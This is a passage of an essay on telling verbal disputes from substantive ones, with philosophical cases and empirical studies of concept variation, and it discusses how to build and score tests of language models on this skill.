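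Chalmers gives the example of a Kantian and a consequentialist who agree on every non-moral fact but disagree about which acts are right. The Kantian thinks rightness depends on duty, and the consequentialist thinks it depends on consequences. If they ban "right", they can still argue about what people ought to do, but "ought" means nearly the same thing. If they ban "ought" too, they may soon be unable to state any disagreement.

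The disputants have run out of words, but this does not prove that their dispute was verbal. It may instead be a bedrock dispute, meaning a substantive dispute that cannot be explained by a more basic one. Chalmers thinks such explanations run in one direction. A dispute about whether mice can see may come down to whether they are conscious, but asking whether they can see does little to clarify a dispute about consciousness. A holist would reply that words form a web in which no stopping point is privileged. Chalmers admits he has no conclusive argument against this view, but he notes that a holist can still accept that some disputes cannot be stated once all moral words are barred.

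He also has no foolproof way to recognise bedrock. There is some evidence that a concept is bedrock if it keeps turning up in analyses of other concepts but resists analysis itself, or if nobody can find a more basic disagreement beneath a dispute about it. Philosophers' views about which concepts are bedrock tend to follow their other commitments. Some moral subjectivists hold that people who agree on all the non-moral facts have only a verbal dispute left, while other philosophers think that the real moral question is still open.

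Bedrock disputes make it hard to generalise from the mill case, because the Kantian and the consequentialist, like Ines and Rolf, agree on the facts and keep contradicting each other. A model that had learned to call all such disputes "verbal" would be right about the mill but, if moral concepts are bedrock, wrong about much of moral philosophy.

### A dispute that no single word explains

Clara and Ivan could at least follow their dispute from one word to the next, but in other disputes changing one word makes no difference.

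Suppose two biologists, Noor and Tom, disagree about whether a mat of microbes on a pond is an organism. Both define an organism as anything that meets at least two of three conditions: it is bounded, it is coordinated, and it reproduces. They agree on all the facts about the mat, but Noor uses all three terms loosely and Tom uses them strictly.

| Word | What both accept about the mat | Noor's meaning | Tom's meaning |
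|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | It has a clear edge but no skin | Has a clear edge | Has a skin |
| Coordinated | Its cells signal to their neighbours, but no part directs the rest | Its cells affect one another | One part directs the rest |
| Reproduces | Pieces break off and grow into new mats, but single cells never do | Produces new mats in any way | Produces new mats from single cells |

Noor finds that the mat meets all three conditions, and Tom finds that it meets none. Suppose they now try to settle what the words mean.

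| Words they settle | Conditions met, for Noor | Conditions met, for Tom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | Dispute continues |
| One, loosely | 3 | 1 | Dispute continues |
| One, strictly | 2 | 0 | Dispute continues |
| One loosely and one strictly | 2 | 1 | Dispute continues |
| Two, loosely | 3 | 2 | Both say it is an organism |
| Two, strictly | 1 | 0 | Both say it is not |

The dispute ends only when Noor and Tom settle two words in the same direction, both loosely or both strictly. More generally, if an organism had to meet k out of n such conditions, the dispute would last until they had settled k words loosely or n − k + 1 strictly. If three of five conditions were required, they could settle four words, two each way, and still disagree.

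This divergence is diffuse, which is a problem for a definition that requires one responsible term. Take the disputed sentence to be "the mat meets at least two of these conditions: it is bounded, it is coordinated, it reproduces". Although Noor and Tom disagree only about words, none of the three words passes Chalmers's rough check, because agreeing on the meaning of any one of them alone would not lead Noor and Tom to agree on the sentence.

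It would be better to let T stand for a group of words. Chalmers comes close to this in a footnote, where he mentions verbal disputes that have an impact on "a group of linked expressions". A defender of the definition could instead return to the shorter sentence, "the mat is an organism", and say that T is "organism". Noor and Tom do apply that word differently, because its meaning depends on the other three. But they would define it in identical terms, so naming it does not explain what went wrong.

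If a scoring key has room for only one term and lists "reproduces", it penalises a model that names "coordinated", which is just as good an answer. If it lists "organism", a model can earn the mark by copying the last word of the disputed sentence, without noticing any of the three differences. The most worrying case is a model that checks the words one at a time, finds that none of them ends the dispute, and wrongly concludes that the dispute is substantive. The same procedure would give the right answer on every item like the mill.

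The method of elimination does work here if Noor and Tom ban all the words at once. They then describe the mat the same way and have nothing left to argue about.

Checking one sentence at a time can also lead to the opposite mistake, calling a substantive dispute verbal. Suppose that Noor and Tom mean the same by every word but disagree about the facts, so their dispute is substantive. Noor believes that the mat has a skin, a part that directs the rest, and single cells that grow into new mats, and Tom believes none of this. Agreeing on any one of these facts would not bring them to agree about whether the mat is an organism. By Chalmers's working test, none of the three disagreements is therefore "part of" the dispute, and someone who stopped there would call it wholly verbal. Testing the compound sentence "at least two of these three things are true of the mat" avoids the mistake, because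 that sentence does pass.

Vermeulen (2013), in *Words Matter*, objects to half of that working test, the requirement that people who agree a restated sentence is true should then agree on the original. For example, Hanna says that John hasn't got a car. Muriel, who has confused "car" with "cat", says that he has, but she also believes that he has just bought a BMW. Even if Muriel agrees with Hanna that John no longer has his Toyota, she can reasonably deny that he has no car. Vermeulen would drop this requirement and keep the other half, that people who agree the restated sentence is false should then agree that the original is false. This change helps with the example of John's car but not with the mat example, where single facts fail both halves of the test.

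### When the responsible word is missing

In some verbal disputes, neither person says the word they understand differently. Vermeulen discusses an example from Jenkins in which one person says that scepticism is mistaken. The other replies that it isn't, because anyone who cannot rule out every possibility of error is in an epistemically defective position. By stipulation, they disagree only because they understand "knowledge" differently.

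Vermeulen explains that the difference over "knowledge" carries over to "scepticism" and "epistemically defective". A model that searched the transcript for a word with two meanings might find either of these and miss "knowledge", and an examiner would have to decide whether to count that as a mistake. Vermeulen also concedes to Jenkins that many disputes are too messy to contain an obvious sentence that one side accepts and the other rejects, although it is often possible to extract one. In a planted dispute, the author supplies that sentence.

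Vermeulen also complains that elimination clears up one exchange but not the wider debate it belongs to. Suppose one philosopher uses "terrorism" for political violence against non-combatants, and another uses it for political violence against some people that is meant to frighten many more. They disagree about whether the victims of terrorism are always non-combatants. If they ban the word, they can stop arguing, but the next two people to discuss terrorism will have the same problem. Vermeulen calls such disputes "vital" and thinks philosophers should resolve them by revising the word's meaning to suit their aims.

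This is a fair complaint about elimination as a way to resolve verbal disputes, but it matters less for a test of whether a dispute is verbal, since Vermeulen agrees that the exchange may be wholly verbal. It also suggests that a short transcript is a poor sample of a debate. Someone who read only these two philosophers would not learn how many other meanings of "terrorism" were in use.

### Dormant tumours

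Cancer biology has a real dispute of this kind. Tumour cells can stop multiplying for a time and later start again, sometimes years after treatment that seemed to have worked. Francq (2026), in *When Verbal Disputes Matter*, traces how biologists came to use "dormancy" and "quiescence" in competing ways to describe this. Francq argues that the resulting dispute is verbal, because no disagreement about the biology remains once the terms have fixed meanings.

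Usage varies in recent reviews of the field. *Dormancy, stemness, and therapy resistance* treats "cancer cell dormancy" and "quiescence" as interchangeable names for a reversible halt in cell division. *Stem Cell Theory of Cancer* instead calls cells quiescent if they have paused temporarily and dormant if they are in persistent arrest. "Dormant cells are quiescent" is therefore true by definition in the first article and false by definition in the second, and a reader has to know how each article uses both words to see why.

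"Dormancy" has still other uses. *Decoding the adaptive survival mechanisms of breast cancer dormancy* (2025) applies the word to cells that divide slowly as well as cells that do not divide. In *Molecular and Immune Mechanisms Governing Cancer Metastasis* (2026), it also covers a tiny tumour that stays the same size because its cells die as fast as they multiply. Whether it is true that a dormant tumour contains no dividing cells may therefore depend on which sense is meant.

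The divergence extends to a third word, "senescence". *Stem Cell Theory of Cancer* reserves it for cells that can no longer divide at all, but *Application of Microfluidic Systems for Breast Cancer Research* reports that scientists often use it interchangeably with "quiescence" without realising it.

These reviews show scattered usage rather than a dispute, because they do not argue with one another. A factual question may also be involved. Truskowski, Amend and Pienta (2023), in *Dormant cancer cells*, ask whether such cells are quiescent, senescent or both, and describe the process as poorly understood. The definitions in *Stem Cell Theory of Cancer* settle part of that question, since by those definitions a dormant cell can start dividing again and a senescent one cannot. If two biologists answered the question differently, an examiner would need to know what each meant by "dormant", "quiescent"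 and "senescent" before deciding whether they disagreed about cells.

Francq also argues that the dispute, even though it is verbal, makes research harder to coordinate and affects what students, doctors and the public learn.

### One word with several definitions

A difference over one word can also be easy to find without explaining the dispute. In *What is the Point of Persistent Disputes?*, Billon and Vellozzo discuss a controversy about mathematical functions that ran from the early eighteenth century to the early twentieth. One disputed claim was that every function is continuous (roughly, its graph has no breaks) except perhaps at a finite number of points. Another was that every continuous function has a definite slope, with the same exception.

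Both claims had apparent counterexamples. In 1829 Dirichlet described a function that is not continuous at any point, and in 1872 Weierstrass described a continuous function that has no definite slope at any point. Some mathematicians replied that such "monsters" were not genuine functions, or did not exist.

That looks like a verbal dispute about "function". In 1870, the mathematician Hankel complained that one leading textbook defined the word in Euler's way, another by a rule it did not explain, a third followed Dirichlet, and a fourth gave no definition. A test author could easily write "verbal" in the answer key and list "function" as the responsible term.

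Billon and Vellozzo think this would be wrong. By 1870, many mathematicians could distinguish functions given by an algebraic formula, functions whose curve one can draw freehand, and "logical" functions, which are arbitrary pairings of values. If the dispute had been verbal, they argue, these separate names should have ended it. But mathematicians went on asking whether all logical functions existed and whether they belonged in mathematics. Poincaré still had doubts about their legitimacy in 1904. Mathematicians also disagreed about rigour, since some thought very precise definitions would make the subject less fruitful. According to Billon and Vellozzo, the dispute ended only when set theory had proved valuable.

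People can understand each other and still quarrel over a label, so the fact that they kept arguing is not decisive on its own. What they argued about is better evidence. Mathematicians could still ask "Do all logical functions exist?" after they had separated the meanings of "function", and that question was not obviously about the word. Billon and Vellozzo conclude that the disputants were trying to work out which understanding of functions was best.

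### The case for one-word items

One-word disputes may still be common in philosophy, and Chalmers gives several plausible examples. In one, some philosophers define physicalism as the view that everything depends on the properties that a completed physics would describe. Others add that those properties must not be mental. If the two sides call these views "physicalism₁" and "physicalism₂", it is hard to find anything they still disagree about, except which view matters more or which one other people have been discussing.

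The word "semantic" is similar. One theorist may use it for whatever linguistic convention attaches to an expression, and another for whatever affects the truth of what a speaker says. Only the first would call the difference between "and" and "but" semantic, and only the second would say the same of who "I" refers to on a given occasion. If they agree on what each kind of property can explain, they have little left to argue about.

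Chalmers gives a general reason to expect such cases. He recommends that philosophers stop asking what X is and ask what can do the job they want X to do. He says the words that describe the job are often "relatively uncontested" even when X is contested. If he is right, many disputes will end after one or two bans, much as the mill dispute does. Free will shows that this isn't always reliable, because many philosophers use "moral responsibility" to describe the job they want free will to do, and they contest that term as well.

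Even a dispute over one word may involve more than two meanings. An early version of Chalmers's article was titled "65,536 Definitions of Physicalism". Sixteen independent yes-or-no choices would give that many definitions (2¹⁶).

One-word items also test a skill that diffuse disputes require. A model that cannot tell that Ines and Rolf use "working" differently is unlikely to identify how uses of "bounded", "coordinated" and "reproduces" differ. Failing the mill item is therefore informative, and its single divergent word makes it easy to see what the model missed.

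Success is less informative, since the mat also requires a model to combine what it finds. As a rough illustration, suppose a model has a 90% chance of noticing each divergent word, independently of the others. It would notice at least one of Noor and Tom's three words 99.9% of the time, but all three only 73% of the time. Such a model might be better at suspecting a verbal dispute about the mat than one about the mill, because it has more clues. But in about a quarter of cases it would leave at least one of the words in its restatement, and Noor and Tom could go on arguing about that.

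## Can the verbal part of a dispute be separated from the substantive part?

Noor and Tom agreed on every fact about the mat and differed only over words. Philosophers who have argued for years may well differ over both facts and words. In Chalmers's account of such disputes, one party takes a sentence S to mean the proposition p and accepts it, while the other takes S to mean the proposition q and rejects it. The dispute is wholly verbal if they agree that p is true and q is false, and partly verbal if they disagree about p, q or both.

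The mill can illustrate every combination. Let S be "the mill is working". Ines takes S to mean that water drives the stones (p), and Rolf takes it to mean that the mill grinds for paying customers (q). In every row below, Ines accepts S and Rolf rejects it.

| What they believe | They disagree about | If both adopt Ines's meaning | If both adopt Rolf's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both think water drives the stones and the mill sells nothing | Neither p nor q | Dispute ends | Dispute ends |
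| As in the first row, but Rolf thinks a hidden motor drives the stones | p | Dispute continues | Dispute ends |
| As in the first row, but Ines thinks a bakery buys the flour | q | Dispute ends | Dispute continues |
| Rolf believes in the motor and Ines believes in the bakery | p and q | Dispute continues | Dispute continues |

The last two columns apply a test from Kocurek, who asks whether the disagreement would survive if either speaker adopted the other's meaning. The disagreement is wholly verbal if it would survive on neither meaning, wholly factual if it would survive on both, and partly verbal if it would survive on only one.

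Kocurek's and Chalmers's accounts give the same labels to the first three rows but not to the fourth. On Chalmers's account, the fourth dispute is partly verbal, because Ines and Rolf mean different things and also disagree about both propositions. On Kocurek's, it is wholly factual, because no change of meaning would end it. Whoever writes this item has to choose between the two published definitions to label it, even though they know everything about the two characters.

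The second row shows that ending a partly verbal dispute may not settle its substantive part. If a mediator persuades Ines to use "working" in Rolf's sense, they will both say that the mill isn't working, even though nobody has checked whether there is a motor under the floor.

The method of elimination handles all four rows well, since banning "working" makes the parties talk directly about the motor and the bakery. But it can find a substantive disagreement inside a dispute that is wholly verbal, as Chalmers admits in a footnote. Suppose Ines and Rolf agree that water drives the stones and that the mill sells nothing, but Ines thinks the volunteers have hired a miller and Rolf thinks they haven't. Ines has never seen the stones turn, and if she learned that there was no miller, she would stop believing that water drives them. If Rolf learned that there was a miller, he would conclude that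 the mill sells flour.

If they came to agree about the miller, either way, they would therefore also agree about whether the mill is "working". Their disagreement about the miller passes Chalmers's provisional test for being part of the dispute, even though they agree on both p and q. Chalmers replies that such cases will not be very common and that the method at least leads the parties to a related question that is real. That is enough for the disputants, but an examiner who used the method to write the answer key would mark a wholly verbal dispute as partly substantive.

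### Questions of the form "What is X?"

Chalmers thinks mixed disputes are normal when philosophers ask what something is. He lists nineteen such questions, from "What is free will?" to "What is a verbal dispute?", and says that verbal disputes are a problem in the literature on almost all of them, though each debate also has substantive elements.

Some philosophers say, for example, that a belief is justified if it is rationally grounded in evidence available to the believer. Others say that it is justified if it comes from a method that tends to lead to the truth. Two philosophers on opposite sides might agree that the first property goes with having good reasons, that the second goes with getting things right, and that both are worth having. If so, their dispute was very likely verbal. Another pair might compare the two properties in the same way and find that they still disagree about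 something.

A better definition can also be more than a change of terminology. Chalmers thinks that mathematicians made substantive progress when they analysed the concept of a limit, because they worked out what sort of mathematical property would serve their purposes, such as defining continuous functions and derivatives.

His general view is that part of any "What is X?" question is terminological and that people can state the rest without using "X". This assumes that the two parts can be separated, at least once the disputants have found the right vocabulary.

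### Where meaning ends and belief begins

The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that there is a sharp line between what people mean and what they believe. He pictured a person's beliefs as a web that the person can adjust in many places to accommodate a surprise. Suppose visitors begin to leave coins in a box at the mill, so Rolf starts to say that the mill is working, although it still sells no flour. He may have decided that the visitors are paying customers, or he may have relaxed what he means by "working", and he might not be able to say which.

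Chalmers replies that verbal disputes do not depend on the distinction Quine attacked, between sentences true by meaning alone and sentences true because of the facts. Even if competent speakers could have a substantive dispute about any sentence, it would not follow that Ines and Rolf are having one.

A reviewer suggested to Chalmers that a follower of Quine could replace the line between verbal and substantive disputes with a scale, on which a dispute is closer to being verbal the more alike the two parties' webs of belief are. Chalmers doubts this would work, because some substantive disputes have little bearing on the parties' other beliefs. In one of his examples, two people agree about everything except whether the number of odd digits among the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits of pi is odd or even. Their webs would be almost identical, but their dispute would be substantive.

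Donald Davidson raised a related difficulty, which Kocurek applies to philosophical disputes in *Modeling Metadisputes*. An interpreter starts from the sentences that a speaker accepts and has to work out both what the speaker believes and what the speaker means. Usually more than one combination of beliefs and meanings will fit. Knowing how other people in the community talk helps, but Davidson thought that even this was unlikely to leave only one combination.

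Someone who plants a dispute can separate its verbal part from its substantive part because they choose each side's meanings and beliefs first, but a reader of a philosophy article has to infer both from the sentences alone.

Knoll calls it "notoriously difficult" to distinguish people who use a word differently from people who have slightly different beliefs about the matter, and thinks it is even harder when the word's meaning is indeterminate. An example from Miranda Vilchis (2021), in *More than merely verbal disputes*, shows why. Two people both associate "kangaroo" with an Australian mammal that has powerful hind legs and a strong tail. Only one also associates it with being a marsupial, and they disagree about whether kangaroos are marsupials. We could say that they have different concepts, which would make the dispute look verbal. But they have the same animal in mind, so we could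 also say that one of them is missing a fact about it.

Miranda Vilchis proposes sorting such cases by whether the parties share a word, a concept and an object, which gives eight combinations. In an ordinary substantive dispute they share all three. In the standard merely verbal dispute they share only the word, as when an English speaker uses "beamer" for a BMW and a German speaker uses it for a video projector. The kangaroo dispute is in between, because the parties share the word and the animal but not the concept.

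This describes the case more clearly, but it gives us no way to find out whether the two people have different concepts of a kangaroo or share one concept but have different beliefs. Miranda Vilchis accepts that we may never separate words, concepts and objects as fully as we would like in our theories.

Logic provides a harder case, which Chalmers credits to Timothy Williamson. The law of excluded middle is the principle that for any statement P, either P or not P. Classical logicians accept it, but intuitionists reject it because they will not assert "P or not P" without a proof of P or a proof of not P. Arguably, this disagreement arises from another one, about whether "not" expresses classical or intuitionistic negation. If so, the dispute seems to fit Chalmers's definition of a verbal dispute, even though it looks like a substantive dispute about logic.

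Chalmers's reply depends on what the logicians think a word *could* mean. If both sides accept that "not" could have either meaning and disagree only about which one it has, their dispute is plausibly verbal. But if one side holds that no word could have the other's supposed meaning, Chalmers thinks the dispute is less obviously verbal. He suggests either saying that it really arises from a disagreement about logic or about which meanings there are, or narrowing the definition of a verbal dispute to cover only disagreements about actual usage.

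The subscript gambit would not help these logicians much. Someone who thinks "not₂" has no coherent meaning will not agree to use it, and a model that proposed it as a neutral way to restate the dispute would have taken a side.

### When the word is worth arguing about

Suppose the county says it will pay to maintain "working mills" but doesn't define the term. Ines and Rolf know each other's definitions and agree about the stones and the flour. Ines still tells the committee the mill is working, and Rolf still says it isn't.

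This is now a metalinguistic negotiation. Kocurek, drawing on work by David Plunkett and Tim Sundell and by Amie Thomasson, explains that speakers can advocate a meaning for a word by using it with that meaning. On this view, when Ines calls the mill "working", she proposes that the others use the word so that it covers this mill, and Rolf can refuse even if he understands her perfectly.

Such speakers seldom announce what they are doing. If Ines said "I plan to use 'working' so that it covers our mill" and Rolf said "I plan not to", they would not contradict each other, since both statements could be true. Kocurek argues that they have to say "it's working" and "it isn't" to express their disagreement. They would use the same words if they disagreed about what was driving the stones.

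The committee could instead ask whether the county should pay for a mill that sells nothing. Ines and Rolf may disagree about that too, and they can do so without using the word "working". Under Chalmers's rules, this disagreement is not part of the original dispute, because it bears on "the mill is working" only through the meaning of "working". The original dispute therefore counts as wholly verbal. But Chalmers also thinks that questions about what a word ought to mean are substantive, and he accepts that a verbal question can have serious practical consequences when a law or contract depends on it.

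A model that labelled this dispute "verbal" would be marked correct. But a further claim that no disagreement remained would be wrong, and Ines might lose the grant. That claim would be correct for the original mill dispute, which has the same dialogue and lacks only the county's announcement.

A standard objection to seeing negotiations over words everywhere is that two people who say they are arguing about free will, and not about the words "free will", would have to be mistaken about their own topic. Plunkett and Sundell have replied to this objection, but it is still a reason to look for some evidence that people care how others use a word before concluding that they are negotiating over it.

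### How many objects are on the table?

Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, discusses an example from Chalmers in which two apples lie on a bare table. Humans say there are two objects on the table. Martians, who count any combination of objects as a further object, say there are three. The obvious solution is to say that there are two "h-objects" and three "m-objects".

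Cohnitz thinks this might not end the argument. The human may insist that there really are no m-objects, and the Martian that the two h-objects are not everything on the table. They may each have a different basic concept of existence, which neither can define in terms the other understands. Cohnitz calls this a *deep* conceptual disagreement. The parties would not disagree if they meant the same thing, but no distinction that both can draw would end the disagreement. In a *shallow* one, such as the dispute over "billion", drawing a distinction is enough. Cohnitz uses "merely verbal dispute" only for shallow cases but thinks that people in deep ones are still talking past each other.

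This conflicts with Chalmers's treatment of bedrock concepts, which allows a dispute to be substantive even when nobody can restate it. Cohnitz objects that philosophers could almost always claim this exemption from restating their disputes, because they typically argue about fundamental notions. Chalmers thinks that people can share a bedrock concept and still say very different things with it. If existence is such a concept, the Martians' strange way of counting does not show that they mean something different by "there are".

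Philosophers have a real dispute very like this one. Some deny that composite objects exist. They accept that there are particles arranged in the shape of a table but say there is no table. Their opponents say there is also a table, though both sides can agree about where every particle is.

Chalmers applies subscripts to this dispute. "Exists₁" covers only simple things such as particles, and to say that a table exists₂ is to say that there are particles arranged as a table. The two sides can then agree that no table exists₁ and that a table exists₂. Both say they still disagree about whether a table *exists*, but they may have no other words to express that disagreement.

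Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, argues that typical disputes about the ontology of physical objects are merely verbal. He asks us to imagine two communities, each of which talks like a different side of the dispute. If the members of each community speak the truth in their own language, the philosophers have nothing to disagree about except which language to speak, and Hirsch thinks they should settle that by appeal to common sense and ordinary language. A review of his collected essays, *Quantifier Variance and Realism*, explains the underlying idea that no concept of existence is metaphysically privileged.

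Ted Sider thinks that the dispute among ontologists about what exists is substantive. His view rests on the idea that some meanings match the world's own divisions better than others do. The two meanings of "bachelor" in Knoll's example of the pope match them equally well, but Sider thinks that one meaning of "exist" matches them best and that ontologists are arguing about what exists in that sense. If he is right, their dispute is substantive, however hard it is to settle.

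Kocurek reports other views as well. Peter van Inwagen holds that "being" has only one meaning. Quine thought that disputes about what exists were no more linguistic than disputes within science. Thomasson and Delia Belleri regard disputes about existence as metalinguistic negotiations over how best to use language.

Kocurek points out that both camps appeal to charity, the principle that we should interpret people so that what they say is reasonable. Ontologists often say that they mean the same thing by "exist", and those who think their disputes are factual accept this claim. Hirsch's side instead accepts what the ontologists say about tables, and concludes that they are wrong about meaning the same thing. Both interpretations imply that someone in the dispute is mistaken.

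One can therefore say that the ontologists mean the same thing by their words but hold different beliefs, or that they hold the same beliefs but mean different things by their words. Kocurek finds it hard to see what fact would show which description is correct. If no fact would, the dispute about whether ontology is verbal may itself be verbal. Kocurek suspects that this view is the most promising, but argues only that it is consistent and worth taking seriously.

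Hirsch does not call every dispute about existence verbal. *Ontological Disagreements, Reference, and Charity* describes his exception for numbers. Platonists say that numbers exist, and nominalists deny it. Nominalists have no easy way to translate talk about numbers into terms they can accept, so they cannot interpret platonists as speaking the truth in a different language. By Hirsch's own test, this dispute is not verbal. Anyone following Hirsch would have to classify disputes about existence one at a time.

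### What a yes-or-no key rewards

A test author who included the dispute about tables would have to label it in the answer key, and the label would presuppose an answer to what philosophers are arguing about. "Verbal" would favour Hirsch and "substantive" would favour Sider, while Thomasson's view hardly fits either label.

Scores could depend heavily on who writes the answer key. Suppose a test contains 100 real disputes, and experts agree on the diagnosis of 60 but split into two camps over the other 40. A model that gets all 60 right and always sides with the first camp on the rest will score 100% if the first camp wrote the key and 60% if the second camp did. The 40-point difference would not reflect the model's skill.

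A model that has learned from planted disputes to answer "verbal" whenever the parties agree on the facts may misclassify bedrock moral disputes. It will also label the dispute about tables verbal, since both sides agree on where all the particles are. If Sider is right, that dispute is substantive, and a test whose answer key follows Hirsch would reward the model for a wrong answer.

Graded answers would help with partly verbal disputes but not with this problem, because Hirsch and Sider do not disagree about how *much* of the dispute is verbal. For questions that have no agreed answer, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) has people rate the arguments for a conclusion and not the conclusion itself. Its reasons are that philosophers often recognise an argument as important even when they reject its conclusion, and that an argument is easier to assess alongside existing arguments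 on the same question.

In the dispute about tables, a model could then earn full marks for either verdict. Raters would check whether it saw that the answer depends on whether one meaning of "exist" is privileged, and whether it said anything sensible about that.

### Facts and meanings in a database

The same difficulty arises in a much more ordinary setting. Allen and Groth wanted to know whether a language model that contradicts a database has made a factual mistake or uses a word in a different sense. The people who maintain the database can correct a factual mistake by supplying the right facts, but they may need to rewrite their definitions if the model uses a word differently.

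The database was Wikidata, a knowledge graph that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "chocolate", "made from material" and "sugar". Allen and Groth drew their 250 facts at random from those matched to 100 Wikipedia summaries, and ran the nine models in July 2024. Wikidata served as the answer key, so every verdict of "false" counted as an error. They then used GPT-4o to decide which of these errors were really disagreements about meaning.

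The models rejected 24.6% of the facts on average. GPT-4o, the most accurate, rejected 10.4%, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, rejected 50.4%. GPT-4o attributed 219 of the 554 total rejections (about 40%) to meaning.

That share varied from 26% of the rejections by Claude 3 Haiku to 52% of those by Mistral-7B, which produced 66 of the 219 cases. Mistral-7B also made the most errors. It seems more likely that muddled reasoning about facts led to many of its supposed disagreements about meaning than that it understood so many words in unusual ways.

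The objection that sugar is only an addition to chocolate is fairly clearly about the words "made from". Allen and Groth's other example, about James II of England, is less clear. According to the summary, James lost the throne in 1688 and his daughter Mary replaced him, ruling jointly with her husband. Wikidata lists James as "followed by" Mary. Claude 3 Haiku rejected this on the grounds that Mary replaced James but did not succeed him directly.

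Allen and Groth treat this as a disagreement about what "followed by" means. But the model may have wrongly believed that somebody else reigned in between. Its short explanation fits either reading, so Davidson's difficulty arises again. The model might also have been confused about both the phrase and the succession, which would make the disagreement partly verbal. GPT-4o did not have that label as an option.

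No person checked GPT-4o's verdicts, some of which concerned its own reasoning because it was also one of the nine models under test. Results from another task suggest that a model may be too lenient a judge. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models propose counterexamples to definitions of 20 concepts. A model judge accepted about twice as many of these as human experts did, although its verdicts on individual items agreed moderately well with theirs. Judging a counterexample also involves deciding whether a word applies to a case, but Drucker and Mahowald did not ask their judge to separate disagreements about meaning from disagreements about fact.

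The human annotators Allen and Groth propose would read each summary and a sentence stating the fact. Those who disagreed with the sentence would say whether they disputed its truth or the meaning of one of its terms. This would replace a model's assessment of someone else's reasoning with people's reports of their own, but it would work only if people can tell when they are disagreeing about a word.

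## Do disputants know that they mean different things?

People find it hard even to guess whether others think about a word as they do. Marti, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023) with questions about animals and American politicians.

### Is a penguin more like a chicken or a whale?

For their first experiment, Marti and colleagues recruited 1,799 people online, half to judge animals and half to judge politicians. Each participant got one target. Someone given "finch", for example, saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals on the list. For each pair, they chose the animal more similar to a finch and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree. Every question came up twice.

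People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, while agreement between different people averaged 50%. Comparing these figures probably exaggerates the difference, because the 50% must come from a stricter measure than the share of matching answers. On a question with two options, random pairs match about half the time when opinion is evenly split and more often when it is not, yet the figure for one target was only 33%. The 50% therefore doesn't show that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree, as Marti and colleagues take it to.

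The clustering is better evidence because it allows for people's inconsistency. A program treats each participant's 36 answers as a string and groups participants with similar strings. Two people who think of finches in the same way should produce the same string, apart from a few slips. Putting everyone in one group would mean treating a great many differences as slips, while giving each person a separate group would fit the answers perfectly but show no pattern. The program therefore balances fit against the number of groups, which is not fixed in advance. Marti and colleagues set the allowance for slips so that two people in the same group would match about as often as people matched themselves.

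With up to 100 people per target, the program found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Marti and colleagues count each group as a variant of the concept. The chance that two random people had the same variant was 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians.

A sample will miss some rare variants. To estimate the total, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to work out how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. If many species turned up only once, there are probably others that nobody caught. The simplest version of the estimate is

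S + ((n − 1)/n) · f₁²/(2f₂)

where S is the number of groups found, n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member, and f₂ is the number with two. Ten groups among 100 people, including four with one member and two with two, would give an estimate of about 14. Using a refined version, Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants.

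The participants were mostly unaware that they meant different things. They expected about two thirds of people to agree with them, whether the true share was close to zero or as high as 80%. Their guesses rose only for the questions on which nearly everyone agreed. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared usually thought they were in the majority.

Two thirds is a reasonable guess for someone who has only their own answer to go on, though Marti and colleagues call this a bias. If every split of opinion from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand, learning one person's answer raises the expected share who give that answer from a half to two thirds. So the participants may not have been self-centred, but they still had little idea which of their answers were unusual.

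### From similarity to meaning

A similarity rating doesn't give a person's definition of a word. One person may think of penguins mainly as swimmers and compare them to whales, while another thinks of them as birds and compares them to chickens. Both would still pick out the same animals, so they would have no verbal dispute about whether something is a penguin.

Some of the differences may not be specific to penguins. Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, asked questions that set an animal's biological class against its habitat or way of life, such as whether a lamb is more like a rat or a rooster. Some people relied on biological class much more than others. In a second experiment, 80 people also judged artefacts, for example whether a train is more like a motorcycle or a platform. People who relied on category for animals tended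 to do so for artefacts too (correlation 0.33). What looks like a difference over the meaning of "penguin" may therefore partly reflect a general difference in how people judge similarity, or even in what they mean by "similar". Duan and Lupyan also found that people with different habits communicated less successfully when paired, so the habit seems to matter outside rating tasks.

In a second experiment, Marti and colleagues asked 1,000 people questions such as "Is a finch smart?" instead of collecting similarity judgements. The clustering gave similar results, with 6 to 11 variants for each animal and 6 to 16 for each politician. Most participants agreed that seals are slippery but were divided over whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may have understood "graceful" differently and thought much the same about seals.

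None of these words is philosophical. In an earlier experiment, *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019) tested some that come closer, including "justice", "freedom" and "honesty". They asked 104 people to decide, for example, whether it is justice or injustice when a murderer is killed. They found about five variants per word, and people again overestimated how many others would agree with them. But the experimenters deliberately used cases likely to divide people, and the answers do not depend only on meaning. Two people who mean the same thing by "justice" may disagree about the murderer because they disagree about whether killing murderers is right.

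A survey question about smoking is a better guide to how people apply a word. Duan and Lupyan describe a study by Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad of the question "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" Afterwards, about half the respondents said they had counted only puffs they had inhaled. While 23% counted only cigarettes they had finished, 54% counted a cigarette after a single puff. Across the 37 concepts in the study, only 51% of respondents chose the most common interpretation. Two people with identical smoking histories could therefore give opposite answers without realising they had understood the question differently.

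These participants, however, were not arguing with anyone. In a dispute, each side already knows that the other gives a different answer. They may not know whether they are using the word differently or disagreeing about the matter itself, and people were not asked to judge that in either Marti and colleagues' study or the smoking study. Disputants can also try to find out by talking to each other.

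### Later evidence

More recent studies support the finding that people's concepts vary, but they do not retest whether people are aware of it. *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people differ only over borderline cases. One group adjusted cartoon faces to look happy, sad or ambiguous, and a second group of 684 people rated the emotions in them. Ratings of happiness varied more for the faces designed to look happy than for the ambiguous ones. But participants rated *how* happy a face looked, and people can differ about that while all calling the face happy.

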